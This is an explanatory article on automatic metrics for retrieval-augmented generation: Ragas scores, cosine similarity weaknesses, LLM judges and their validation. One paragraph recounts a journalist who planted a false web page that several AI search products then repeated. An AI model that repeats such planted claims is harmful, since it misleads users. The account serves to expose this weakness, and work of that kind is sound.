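# Embedding-similarity and LLM-scored relevance metrics for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation

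## Retrieval-augmented generation and what its automatic scores measure

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a two-step method for answering questions. A search program finds passages in a collection of documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Part of its appeal is that an operator can correct the system by changing the documents, without retraining the model, and a reader can look up the passages behind an answer.

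Developers commonly grade these systems with automatic scores for faithfulness, context relevance and answer relevance. The scores come from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts), a second language model acting as a judge, or both. Developers want the scores to track grounding, meaning that the answer rests on evidence in the retrieved passages.

### One question, four relations

Suppose a town council uses a RAG system to answer questions about its notices, and a haulier asks, "When did Alder Bridge reopen to lorries?" The software has already cut the notices into short passages and computed an embedding for each one. Lewis and colleagues did this with a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which came to 21 million chunks of 100 words. When the question arrives, the software computes its embedding and retrieves the passages with the nearest embeddings, typically a handful (five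 or ten when Lewis and colleagues trained their system). The language model receives these passages, called the context, together with the question and writes the answer. In this example, the nearest passage reads "Alder Bridge reopened to lorries in May 2021" and the model answers "It reopened to lorries in May 2021."

There are four relations in this small scene, and each can go wrong without the others.

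| Relation | Name | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Question and context | Context relevance | The search returns the ferry timetable |
| Context and answer | Faithfulness | The answer adds that the repairs cost £2 million, which no passage mentions |
| Question and answer | Answer relevance | The answer recounts the bridge's history and gives no date |
| Answer and world | Truth | The notice has a misprint, and lorries in fact waited until May 2022 |

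The first three names follow *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a widely used scoring framework that counts an answer as faithful if its claims can be inferred from the context and explicitly leaves factuality out of answer relevance. Developers score the relations separately because a bad answer can have more than one cause. *ragR* (2026), which describes a RAG package for R, reports several metrics for this reason, since together they help show whether the search or the writing failed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers a rule of thumb: developers should improve the ordering of the passages if the search finds the right documents but faithfulness is still low, while high faithfulness with unhelpful answers probably means the context lacks something.

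None of the three scores measures whether the answer is true. In the misprint case, the passage fits the question, the answer repeats the passage, and the answer gives a date, as the haulier asked. All three scores could therefore be perfect even though the date is wrong by a year.

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). He put himself first and cited a championship that did not exist. Futurism reported that within a day Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claims, while Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The answers that repeated the claims were faithful when judged against his page alone.

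An answer can also be correct without being supported by the retrieved text. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have had partial support, since a passage can hold clues without the exact words. Others presumably came from what the model had learned in training, so they were correct but ungrounded. RAG evaluation counts a statement that the context does not support as a hallucination even when it is correct, so a faithfulness score should penalize it, though users may not want this. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats faithfulness and factuality as a trade-off and proposes a method for choosing, for each request, whether to prioritize the prompt, the retrieved text or the model's own memory.

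### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers of fixed length, often around a thousand, so that texts on similar matters lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one treats them as arrows from a common origin:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so that only direction counts. The result runs from −1 to 1. (The retriever of Lewis and colleagues skipped the division and ranked by the top line alone, which gives the same order when all the arrows have the same length.)

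This example uses only three numbers per text to show the arithmetic. The haulier's question has the invented embedding (2, 2, 1), whose length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

| Passage | Invented embedding | Length | Product with question | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Bridge reopened to lorries in May 2021 | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Alder Bridge did not reopen to lorries in May 2021 | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 12 + 4 + 3 = 19 | 19/21 ≈ 0.90 |
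| The ferry timetable changes in June | (1, −2, 2) | 3 | 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 | 0 |

The ferry passage drops out, as it should, but the denial ranks slightly above the statement. The cosine similarity between those two passages is 20/21, or about 0.95.

These vectors were chosen to give that result, but real embeddings often give it too. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) compared a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available" with two altered versions. The cosine similarity to the original was 0.96 after a harmless rewording to "may very well be available" and 0.98 after inserting "not". In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) ran a similar comparison on nine embedding models with the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Its similarity to a close paraphrase ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and its similarity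 to its own negation from 0.93 to 0.97. Eight models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

The reason lies mostly in training. Developers typically train an embedding model on many pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that each pair moves closer while other texts move away. Nearly all of those other texts are about something else, so topic alone is enough to get most of the training examples right, and a "not" or a changed year seldom affects the result. This is a minor defect in a search engine, because the haulier would still want to see a passage denying that the bridge reopened.

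In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tried to train away this insensitivity by adding examples in which a near-identical sentence with a changed meaning counted as a non-match. The edits included negations and swapped roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Search quality on a collection of unrelated test sets fell by 8 to 9% for three small models and by 40% for a larger one, and the models still did not cleanly separate the altered sentences from the originals. Results from four models under a fixed training budget are not conclusive, but they suggest that some of the insensitivity comes with being good at finding texts on a topic, at least when a single embedding has to capture both topic and exact meaning.

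Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" along with two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% in one and 5% in the other. The right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For four-digit whole numbers, the form a year takes, the average was 50%. The dataset excludes date comparisons, so the evidence on dates is more illustrative. *TEMPS* (2026) gives the example of a question about who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017. Two passages about Directors-General are equally on topic, but only one covers the right years, and a topical relevance score cannot distinguish them.

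Embeddings carry some information about negation, but a developer who applies one cosine cutoff to ordinary text, where word overlap varies, cannot count on it. A negation keeps nearly all the words of a sentence while a paraphrase replaces many of them, so comparing their similarity scores partly measures shared vocabulary unless word overlap is matched. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, held word overlap equal in a small set of test pairs. The two best of nine model configurations then distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn case of one kind scores higher than one of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) Cao also found that among sentence pairs people had rated nearly equivalent, the models put the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases.

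### The LLM judge

The other method uses a language model as a judge. The developer writes a prompt that contains the texts and asks the model, for instance, to answer yes or no to whether a passage supports a statement, or to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. A program collects the replies and converts them into a score. Because the judge processes both texts together, a "not" in one of them can directly change its answer, whereas cosine similarity compares embeddings computed separately for each text.

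Embedding distance and LLM judges can differ widely in how well they detect unsupported answers. Kersting and colleagues had people label 160 answers to questions about US federal regulations. Cosine distance to the nearest text in the regulations separated supported answers from unsupported or contradicted ones with an AUROC of 0.685. On the same task, a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad answers) of 0.986. That comparison excluded partly supported answers, and the judge had also written the questions, which may have helped it. The judge had more difficulty with partial support, and it matched the human label only 69% of the time when choosing among four grades of support.

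LLM judges are now the dominant way of evaluating language models, according to Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who tested 21 of them over about 541,000 judgments. Their main complaint concerns how developers check a judge. The usual figure is the share of items on which judge and human agree, and some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

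κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. The raw figure also leaves out items that the experts called ties. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, kappa ranged from 0.27 for the weakest judge to 0.88 for the strongest, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Repeatability is a poor guide to that choice, because two judges each gave almost the same verdicts every time but still strongly favoured answers based on their position in the pair. Most of this testing used paired comparisons, while a RAG judge usually grades one answer or passage at a time, so the position problem applies only in part. A RAG judge can still give consistent verdicts that are wrong.

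### Scores with and without a reference answer

Automatic scores can be reference-based or reference-free, and either kind can use cosine similarity between embeddings or an LLM judge. A reference-based score compares the system's output with something a person supplied beforehand, such as a correct answer or a list of relevant documents. A reference-free score uses only the question, the context and the answer. If someone has checked the reference, a reference-based score gives some evidence of truth, whereas a reference-free score can do so only through facts the judge model learned in training.

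The older reference-based scores count shared words. BLEU measures how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) defines ROUGE-L as the length of the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "It reopened in May 2021", the wrong answer "It reopened in May 2012" shares four of the five words and has a ROUGE-L of 0.8, while the acceptable answer "Lorries have crossed since spring 2021" shares one and has a ROUGE-L of 0.2.

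BLEU and ROUGE need reference answers, but Es and colleagues point out that developers building a RAG system over a company's own documents usually have no reference answers or annotated data. Reference answers are also awkward to write when a question has many good answers, which is why *Agentic Large Language Models* calls these measures of limited use. People can grade the answers directly, but *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes human evaluation as high in quality, expensive and hard to scale. About a third of the 128 highly cited RAG studies that Brown and colleagues reviewed reported human ratings of some kind. Developers who change the passage length or the prompt want a score the same day, and a reference-free metric gives them one for the cost of some calls to a model.

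Because the score is so quick to compute, developers also tune their systems against it, keeping the changes that raise it. Some of those changes are real improvements. Removing the unsupported remark about the £2 million from the bridge answer raises both its faithfulness score and its grounding. Repeating more of the haulier's own wording may well raise a similarity score without changing the evidence for the answer. So for each use or test of one of these scores, it matters which changes in the output raise it and whether those changes improve grounding.

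## The Ragas framework: three scores and their first test

Ragas (Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment) is an open-source Python library introduced in a 2023 article of the same name. Es and colleagues published the prompts and formulas behind its three scores, so anyone can work out by hand which changes to an answer or a passage raise each one. None of the scores requires a reference answer. The original version used one model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, as the judge for all the prompts.

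Suppose the haulier asks again when Alder Bridge reopened to lorries, and this time the search returns a single ten-sentence notice. One sentence gives the date, May 2021, another says the council replaced the deck, and a third gives the weight limit, 40 tonnes. The other seven cover the contractor, the footpath and similar matters. The model answers: "Alder Bridge reopened to lorries in May 2021, after the council had replaced the deck. It has a weight limit of 40 tonnes, and the repairs cost £2 million." The notice does not mention the cost.

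### Faithfulness

The judge scores faithfulness in two steps. The first prompt contains the question and the answer, and tells the judge to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The second contains the context and the list of statements. It asks for a brief explanation of each statement and then a yes or no on whether the context supports it. The score is the share of statements that pass:

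F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number the judge accepts.

| Statement | Does the notice support it? |
|---|---|
| Alder Bridge reopened to lorries in May 2021 | Yes |
| The council had replaced the deck | Yes |
| The bridge has a weight limit of 40 tonnes | Yes |
| The repairs cost £2 million | No |

So F = 3/4 = 0.75. Deleting the remark about the cost would raise the score to 1, but padding the answer would also raise it. If the model keeps the £2 million claim and adds four more facts from the notice, seven of eight statements are supported and F rises to about 0.88, even though the unsupported claim is still in the answer.

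The formula weights every statement equally, so the answer would also have scored 0.75 if the date had been invented and the cost had been in the notice. The *Faithfulness* page of the current Ragas documentation has a similar example, in which an answer about where and when Einstein was born gives the right country but the wrong day. One of the two statements passes, so the score is 0.5.

The score also depends on how the judge splits the answer into claims. In *RAG-Zeval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge model to score answers by the same ratio, and they showed its output for the same answer before and after training. The answer concerned the launch price of the PlayStation 3. Before training, the judge found three claims and accepted one, for a score of 1/3. After training, it split the sentence about prices into two claims, one for each version of the console, and accepted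 both, which raised the score to 3/4. The judge compared the claims with a correct answer, whereas a faithfulness check would use retrieved passages, but the arithmetic is the same.

Under a looser definition that counts a claim as faithful unless the context contradicts it, the bridge answer would score 1.0 even with the £2 million figure included.

### Answer relevance

For answer relevance, the judge works backwards. It sees only the answer and writes a question that the answer would fit, and it does this n times. An embedding model (text-embedding-ada-002 in 2023) then computes embeddings for the new questions and for the original one. The score is the average cosine similarity between them:

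AR = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)]

The cosines in this example are invented.

| Question regenerated from the answer | Cosine with the haulier's question |
|---|---|
| When could lorries use Alder Bridge again? | 0.95 |
| When did Alder Bridge reopen, and what is its weight limit? | 0.90 |
| What work did the council do on Alder Bridge, and what did it cost? | 0.85 |

The average is 0.90. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* explains the reasoning behind the score, which is that if an answer addresses the question, one can probably reconstruct the question from the answer alone. Extra information, such as the cost in the third row, makes the regenerated questions less similar to the original, and so do omissions. In the documentation's example, someone asks where France is and what its capital is, but the answer mentions only western Europe, so the regenerated questions are all about location.

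This calculation does not use the context. If the model had written 2012 instead of 2021, the judge would very likely have produced the same three questions, and the score would have stayed at about 0.90. Answering only "May 2021" would satisfy most hauliers, but it should score badly because the judge could not infer from it that the question was about Alder Bridge. The formula therefore favours answers that restate the question.

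Even a good answer does not reach 1. Ragas scores a direct and correct answer about the date of the first Super Bowl at 0.917. A score of 0.90 therefore has no obvious meaning by itself. The score also depends on the embedding model, which researchers at Ericsson later varied in a test on telecom questions.

### Context relevance

The third score concerns the search. The judge receives the question and the context and copies out, without changes, the sentences that could help answer the question. If it finds none, or believes the context cannot answer the question, it replies "Insufficient Information". The score is a ratio of sentence counts:

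CR = extracted sentences / all sentences in the context

Only one of the ten sentences in the notice gives the date, so CR = 0.1 out of a maximum of 1, even though the search found a notice that answers the question completely. A developer could raise the score by editing the notice.

| Context | Extracted | Total | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notice | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Full notice, with semicolons joining its sentences into four | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
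| Notice cut to five sentences, including the date | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| The date sentence alone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Every row contains the same evidence for the date. The last cut multiplies the score by ten and removes the sentences about the deck and the weight limit. If the answer stayed the same, its faithfulness would drop from 0.75 to 0.25.

Es and colleagues penalize length deliberately. They define a relevant context as one that contains only what the question needs, because long contexts cost money to process and language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long passage. By that definition 0.1 is correct, since nine tenths of the notice is surplus. But a developer could mistake 0.1 for a failed search. Passage length is a setting, and halving it may nearly double the score even though the search finds the same facts in the same documents. An early release note,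 for version 0.0.6, recommended something similar. As reproduced by the software security company Safety, it advised users who wanted a better score to "optimize the amount of information present in the retrieved context". The library computed the score differently then, with a mix of OpenAI models and other text-comparison models, but the advice suits the later formula equally well.

The ratio also doesn't account for evidence that the search missed. If a question needs facts from two notices and the search returns only one, the context can still score high unless the judge detects the gap and replies "Insufficient Information".

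### The WikiEval test

To check the scores against human opinion, Es and colleagues built a dataset called WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after their model's reported training cutoff. ChatGPT wrote one question per page that the opening section could fully answer, then answered it with that section as context. For each score, the researchers also made deliberately worse examples for comparison.

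| Score | Better item | Worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The answer written from the opening section | An answer ChatGPT wrote with no context |
| Answer relevance | The same answer | An answer ChatGPT wrote when told to be incomplete |
| Context relevance | The opening section | The same section plus sentences gathered through links to the page |

For a few pages without incoming links, ChatGPT supplied the extra sentences. Two annotators then chose the better item in each pair. They agreed about 95% of the time on faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% on answer relevance, and they settled the rest by discussion. A metric's accuracy was the fraction of pairs in which it gave the higher score to the item the annotators preferred, so guessing would yield 0.50.

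For comparison, the researchers also asked ChatGPT to make the same judgments with two simpler prompts. One defined the quality being judged and asked for a score from 0 to 10, and the other asked the model to pick the better item.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Direct choice | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

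Breaking the task into small steps clearly helped an LLM judge of that generation. On faithfulness, Ragas agreed with the annotators as often as they agreed with each other. The results in the other columns are weaker. With 50 pairs, a score of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.81, and its lead over the 0-to-10 prompt amounts to three or four pairs. The 0.40 for direct choice is worse than chance, though random guessing would score that low about one time in ten. Es and colleagues presented Ragas in March 2024 among the system demonstrations at a computational linguistics conference. Fifty pages is a reasonable size for a demonstration, but a small basis for the trust developers have since placed in the scores.

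The more serious limit is that the worse answer in a pair will often be wrong from start to finish, because it comes from a model answering questions about events after its training with nothing to read. In the faithfulness pair that Es and colleagues print, about the film *Oppenheimer*, the better answer follows the context in naming Christopher Nolan as director and Cillian Murphy as star, while the worse one names James Cameron and Tom Cruise. Any sensible judge would give the first answer 1 and the second 0. RAG systems in use more often produce answers like the bridge example, with three supported statements and one invented cost, and WikiEval contains few such cases because of how the researchers made it. An accuracy of 0.95 on these pairs is therefore good evidence that the score can distinguish an answer based on the context from one that ignores it, but weak evidence that it would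 detect a single invented detail such as the £2 million cost.

The pairwise test also doesn't show what a particular score means. A metric that gave every better answer 0.5 and every worse one 0.4 would have ranked every pair correctly. This matters because developers usually look at one system's answers at a time and want to know whether a score like 0.75 is acceptable.

The answer relevance pairs were harder, and the researchers attribute the 0.78 largely to the often very subtle differences between answers. The difference is obvious in the example they print, where the question is when and where an Indian rocket will launch. The worse answer begins by stating that the date and time "have not been provided" and then mentions weather satellites. That opening repeats much of the question's wording, so a question regenerated from it could be quite close to the original. The formula may have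 misjudged some pairs for this reason, though the published figures do not break down the errors.

Context relevance agreed with the annotators least often, on what looks like the easiest test. In every pair, the worse context was the better one with more text added, so a program that always chose the shorter context would presumably have agreed with the annotators nearly every time. In Es and colleagues' example, the question is when an Indian clock tower was completed and whom it was named after. The short context has two sentences, one of which gives both facts. The long context adds six more, not counting a stray heading. If the judge extracts only the one sentence, the short context scores 1/2 and the long one 1/8. But the added text repeats both facts, and a judge that also extracts the repetitions gives the long context 3/8. A less consistent judge could easily reverse the order. The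 researchers found that ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in longer contexts, so agreement was only 0.70 even though the larger denominator already lowered the worse context's score.

The test did not involve retrieval. Every better context was a section that ChatGPT had used to write the question, so WikiEval contains no passages on the right topic with the wrong year and no questions that the documents cannot answer.

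### How later work counts ties

A faithfulness score is a ratio of small whole numbers, so two answers often receive the same score, and researchers must decide how to count the tie. For the prompt that asked for a score from 0 to 10, Es and colleagues broke ties at random, which pulls the result towards 0.50. If that prompt ranked every untied pair correctly but gave equal scores in 56% of pairs, it would average 0.72, the figure they report for it on faithfulness. So the 0.72 may reflect wrong preferences, frequent ties or both.

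Li and colleagues reran the faithfulness test with newer judges, counting ties first as right, then as half right, then as wrong. The way ties are counted can affect the score more than the choice of metric. A judge that gave every answer a perfect score would get 1.0 by the first count, 0.5 by the second and 0 by the third. Some of their results are below.

| Method | Judge | Ties right | Ties half right | Ties wrong |
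|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Ragas | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TruLens | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| RAG-Zeval | Trained Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE-L | None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

TruLens is another evaluation framework, whose judge scores an answer without splitting it into claims. The gap between its first and last figures means that it tied on 28% of pairs, or about 14 of the 50. These ties don't show in the first column, where its score is perfect.

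Li and colleagues attribute this three-way count to Es and colleagues, who mention only the random rule for the 0-to-10 prompt in their article, so it is unclear how ties were counted in the 2023 figure of 0.95. That figure equals 47.5 of 50 pairs, which would fit half credit for one tie.

ROUGE-L, in the last row of the table, measures words shared in the same order. It uses no judge and does not identify claims, yet on the strictest count it did as well as Ragas with GPT-4o. An answer written from a passage tends to reuse its words, while one written without it relies on guesses for the names and dates, and even a slight difference in overlap is enough to decide a pairwise test. Most of WikiEval's faithfulness pairs can therefore be separated by vocabulary, so a high score on them does not show that a metric checks claims. Ragas surely does check claims in some sense, since its prompts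 ask for that, but this dataset is poorly suited to showing it.

### What Ragas computes now

The 2023 figures were obtained with a judge and prompts that current users of the library are unlikely to be running. By version 0.1.13, Es and colleagues had changed the default judge to GPT-4o mini. They released version 0.4.0 in December 2025 and version 0.4.3 in January 2026, and the latter was still the latest release in November 2026. Two of the three metrics still use their original formulas, while the third keeps its name but no longer uses its original formula.

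| Score | In the 2023 article | In current versions |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Supported statements over all statements | Same formula |
| Answer relevance | Mean cosine with regenerated questions | Same formula, with three questions by default; also called response relevancy |
| Context relevance | Extracted sentences over all sentences | Average of two ratings by a judge, each from 0 to 2 |
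| Context precision | Absent | How high the search ranks the useful passages |
| Context recall | Absent | Share of a reference answer's claims that the context supports |

Some details of how Ragas measures faithfulness have changed. Since version 0.1.14, developers have been able to replace the judge in the second step with HHEM, a small free classifier from Vectara that detects unsupported text. The release notes at Safety list a new instruction for splitting answers into statements in version 0.2.14, and the PlayStation example shows how much the splitting can matter. Developers can also write their own instructions. One sample in Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* instructs the judge to be very strict and accept only what the context states directly or strongly implies. Two teams that both report a faithfulness of 0.85 may have used different judges, split answers differently, and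 applied different standards for what counts as supported.

The library also offers a cheaper alternative, response groundedness. A judge rates the whole answer once under each of two prompts, as 0 (unsupported), 1 (partly supported) or 2 (fully supported), and the score is the average rating divided by 2. The bridge answer would presumably get two ratings of 1 and so score 0.5, compared with 0.75 for faithfulness. Padding does not in itself raise this score, but the score also does not show which claim failed.

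Answer relevance seems to have gained a rule about evasive replies since the 2023 article, which has none. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* documents a copy of the Ragas method in which the judge also flags noncommittal answers, and the score drops to 0 if it flags every generation. Without this rule, an evasive reply can score high, because a judge given "I could not find out when Alder Bridge reopened to lorries" would regenerate the haulier's question almost word for word. But the rule also gives a 0 to an abstention (a reply that declines to answer because the evidence is missing), even when the notices do not contain the date and abstaining is the right response.

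Es and colleagues renamed context relevance to context precision in version 0.0.16. In version 0.0.19 they introduced a precision score based on ranking and restored context relevance alongside it, but they removed context relevance from the library in version 0.1.11. The name returned in version 0.2.14 with a group of metrics labelled as Nvidia's. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* explains that the developers deliberately abandoned the sentence ratio because an overall rating takes less computation and avoids errors about where sentences begin and end.

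The new version largely removes the dependence on length. A judge uses two prompts to rate how relevant the retrieved passages as a whole are to the question. It would probably give the ten-sentence notice a 2 both times, which would raise the score from 0.1 to 1.0 with the same notice and question. The new score is also coarse, since two ratings on a three-point scale can average to only five values. Context relevance figures from 2023 and 2026 therefore measure different quantities, and the documentation does not make this easy to spot. Ragas' *List of available metrics* leaves context relevance out of the scores for RAG and has a separate heading for the Nvidia group, while the migration guide for version 0.4 still describes it as the percentage of the retrieved context that is relevant.

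The list does include two scores for the search, context precision and context recall. For precision, a judge compares each passage with a reference answer and marks it useful or not. For each useful passage, the formula computes the share of passages from the top of the list down to that one that are useful, then averages these shares. If the bridge notice comes first and the ferry timetable second, the score is 1. If the timetable comes first, the share at the notice is 1/2, and so is the score. Ragas' *Context Precision* gives the same example with the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate. Surplus text inside a passage no longer lowers the score, and neither do useless passages at the end of the list, so a developer could add twenty ferry timetables after the notice and still score 1.

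A developer without reference answers can use a variant called context utilization, in which the judge compares the passages with the system's own answer. With this variant, a failed search can still score well. Suppose the search returns a notice about a different Alder Bridge in another county, and the model takes its date from there. The score can be 1 because the notice was useful for producing that answer.

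Context recall detects evidence that the search missed, which the 2023 ratio did not. A judge splits a reference answer into claims and checks each against the context, so removing a passage can lower the score but should never raise it. If the reference answer gives both the date and the weight limit, the date sentence alone scores 0.5. This method depends on the judge using only the context, which is doubtful in an example from Ragas' *Context Recall* documentation. The reference answer places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the only retrieved passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The printed score is 1.0, even though the passage does not mention the tower. The judge, GPT-4o mini, may have accepted the claim because it presumably learned the tower's location in training.

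## Ericsson's telecom test of the answer relevance score

In 2024 a team at Ericsson's research centre in Bangalore tested the Ragas scores on questions about mobile network standards. They ran the same questions through several embedding models and two kinds of generator. The answer relevance score depended far more on the embedding model than on whether the search had found the right passage.

### The set-up and the results

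In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) used 715 test questions and reference answers that telecom experts had written from the standards of 3GPP, the body that specifies mobile networks. The search returned only one passage per question, so the researchers could separate answers written from the right passage (roughly 70%) from those written from a wrong one.

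Ragas gave the Ericsson team scores without the steps behind them, and these sometimes conflicted with the experts' own scores. The team therefore modified the library to save the LLM judge's intermediate outputs for the experts to read. In one case, the system correctly answered that a feature called CAMEL Phase 3 is a prerequisite for MSP Phase 2. The judge marked every statement it had extracted from this answer as unsupported, for a faithfulness of 0. Yet the context relevance prompt, used to extract useful sentences from the passage, produced a sentence stating that same fact. For answer relevance, the experts found that some of the questions regenerated from the answers were trivial paraphrases and others were wrong.

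The researchers also computed factual correctness, a reference-based score. A judge sorts statements into those found in both the answer and the reference (TP), those only in the answer (FP) and those only in the reference (FN):

FC = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

Suppose the reference gives Alder Bridge's reopening date and weight limit, while the answer gives the date and an invented cost. Each count is 1, so FC = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

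In the table, "right" and "wrong" describe the retrieved passage, and "adapted" models had extra training on telecom text. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was the judge for every row except the last.

| Embedding model | Generator | Answer relevance, right | Answer relevance, wrong | Factual correctness, right | Factual correctness, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
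| BGE, adapted | Mistral | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| BGE, adapted | Mistral, tuned | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| LLM-Embedder | Mistral | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| LLM-Embedder, adapted | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| LLM-Embedder, adapted | Mistral, tuned | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| ada-002 (probably) | GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

A wrong passage cut factual correctness by 0.44 to 0.55 but never lowered answer relevance by more than 0.05. Raw gaps can mislead when scores have different spreads, so standard deviations give a fairer comparison. In the first row, the relevance gap is about 0.4 standard deviations and the correctness gap about 1.7. If the relevance scores are roughly bell-shaped, an answer from a right passage would score higher than one from a wrong passage about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is highest in the GPT-3.5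 row, at about 70%, and the two rows with a tuned generator show no relevance gap.

The score's definition allows this. A model given the wrong passage can still write an answer that addresses the question, and *RESIN* (2026), which reports answer relevance for a retrieval system, notes that an incorrect answer can still be relevant. The Ericsson experts judged whether answers were correct but did not rate relevance separately, so the study cannot show how well the score matches human judgments of relevance. Still, the results show that developers should not use the score to check whether the search worked.

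### Which component moved the score

The tuned Mistral was almost certainly the generator, although Roychowdhury and colleagues list it as the judge in one table. Their text and a second table identify it as the generator, and the faithfulness and correctness figures in the two tables nearly match. For the GPT-3.5 row, the table lists adapted BGE as the embedding model, but the caption lists OpenAI's ada-002. BGE was probably used for the search and ada-002 for the scoring, because the search in that row found the right passage for 526 questions, exactly as many as adapted BGE found elsewhere.

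The four rows with the untuned Mistral as generator isolate the effect of the embedding model fairly well. With the right passage, answer relevance was 0.55, 0.70, 0.78 or 0.90 depending on the embedding model. Factual correctness stayed at 0.76 or 0.77 and faithfulness at 0.91, so the answers were presumably much the same. Each embedding model was apparently used for both retrieval and scoring, and the set of questions with a right passage changed slightly from row to row, but this could hardly explain a difference of 0.35 in answer relevance.

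Adapting BGE to telecom text improved retrieval but lowered the answer relevance score. The adapted model ranked the right passage first for 72.7% of questions, up from 69.1%, and placed it in the top five for 91.0%, up from 84.8%. Answer relevance fell from 0.78 to 0.55, so a developer who watched only that score would probably undo the change.

Changing the generator had a large effect too. With adapted BGE, replacing Mistral with the tuned version lowered answer relevance from 0.55 to 0.36, while factual correctness rose from 0.76 to 0.82. The other pair of rows shows the same pattern. The tuned model may have learned to write brief answers like those in the training set, which give the judge less information for reconstructing the question. Its answers did have embeddings closer to those of the reference answers, with a cosine of 0.84 instead of 0.57. But Roychowdhury and colleagues do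 not report answer lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

The judge's effect is unknown because the only row with a different judge, the GPT-3.5 row, also has a different generator and probably a different embedding model for scoring.

Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 are old models now, and a current judge would regenerate better questions. But it would not fix the scale of the cosine, because that comes from the embedding model.

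### Why cosine values have no common scale

Many models crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so all texts share much of their direction. If embeddings instead pointed evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0. For example, suppose one model embeds three texts as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and another model gives the same embeddings but with 2 as the third number. The cosines between pairs rise from 0, 0 and −1 to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6.

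| Pair | Cosine, third number 0 | Cosine, third number 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first text and itself | 1 | 5/5 = 1 |
| The first and second texts | 0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| The first and third texts | −1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The order of the pairs is the same, but scores that could range from −1 to 1 now fall between 0.6 and 1. This happens to be roughly the range the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) gives for its first BGE models, the family used at Ericsson. BAAI warns in *bge-base-en* (2023) that a similarity above 0.5 does not mean two sentences are similar, and that the order of scores matters rather than their absolute value.

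BAAI attributes the narrow range to a training setting called temperature, which was 0.01. Training divides each cosine by the temperature, so if the right match scores 0.05 higher than a wrong one, the difference becomes 5. After an exponential step, the right match has about 150 times the weight of the wrong one, and further training does little to push unrelated texts apart. BAAI released version 1.5 of the models partly to spread the scores out.

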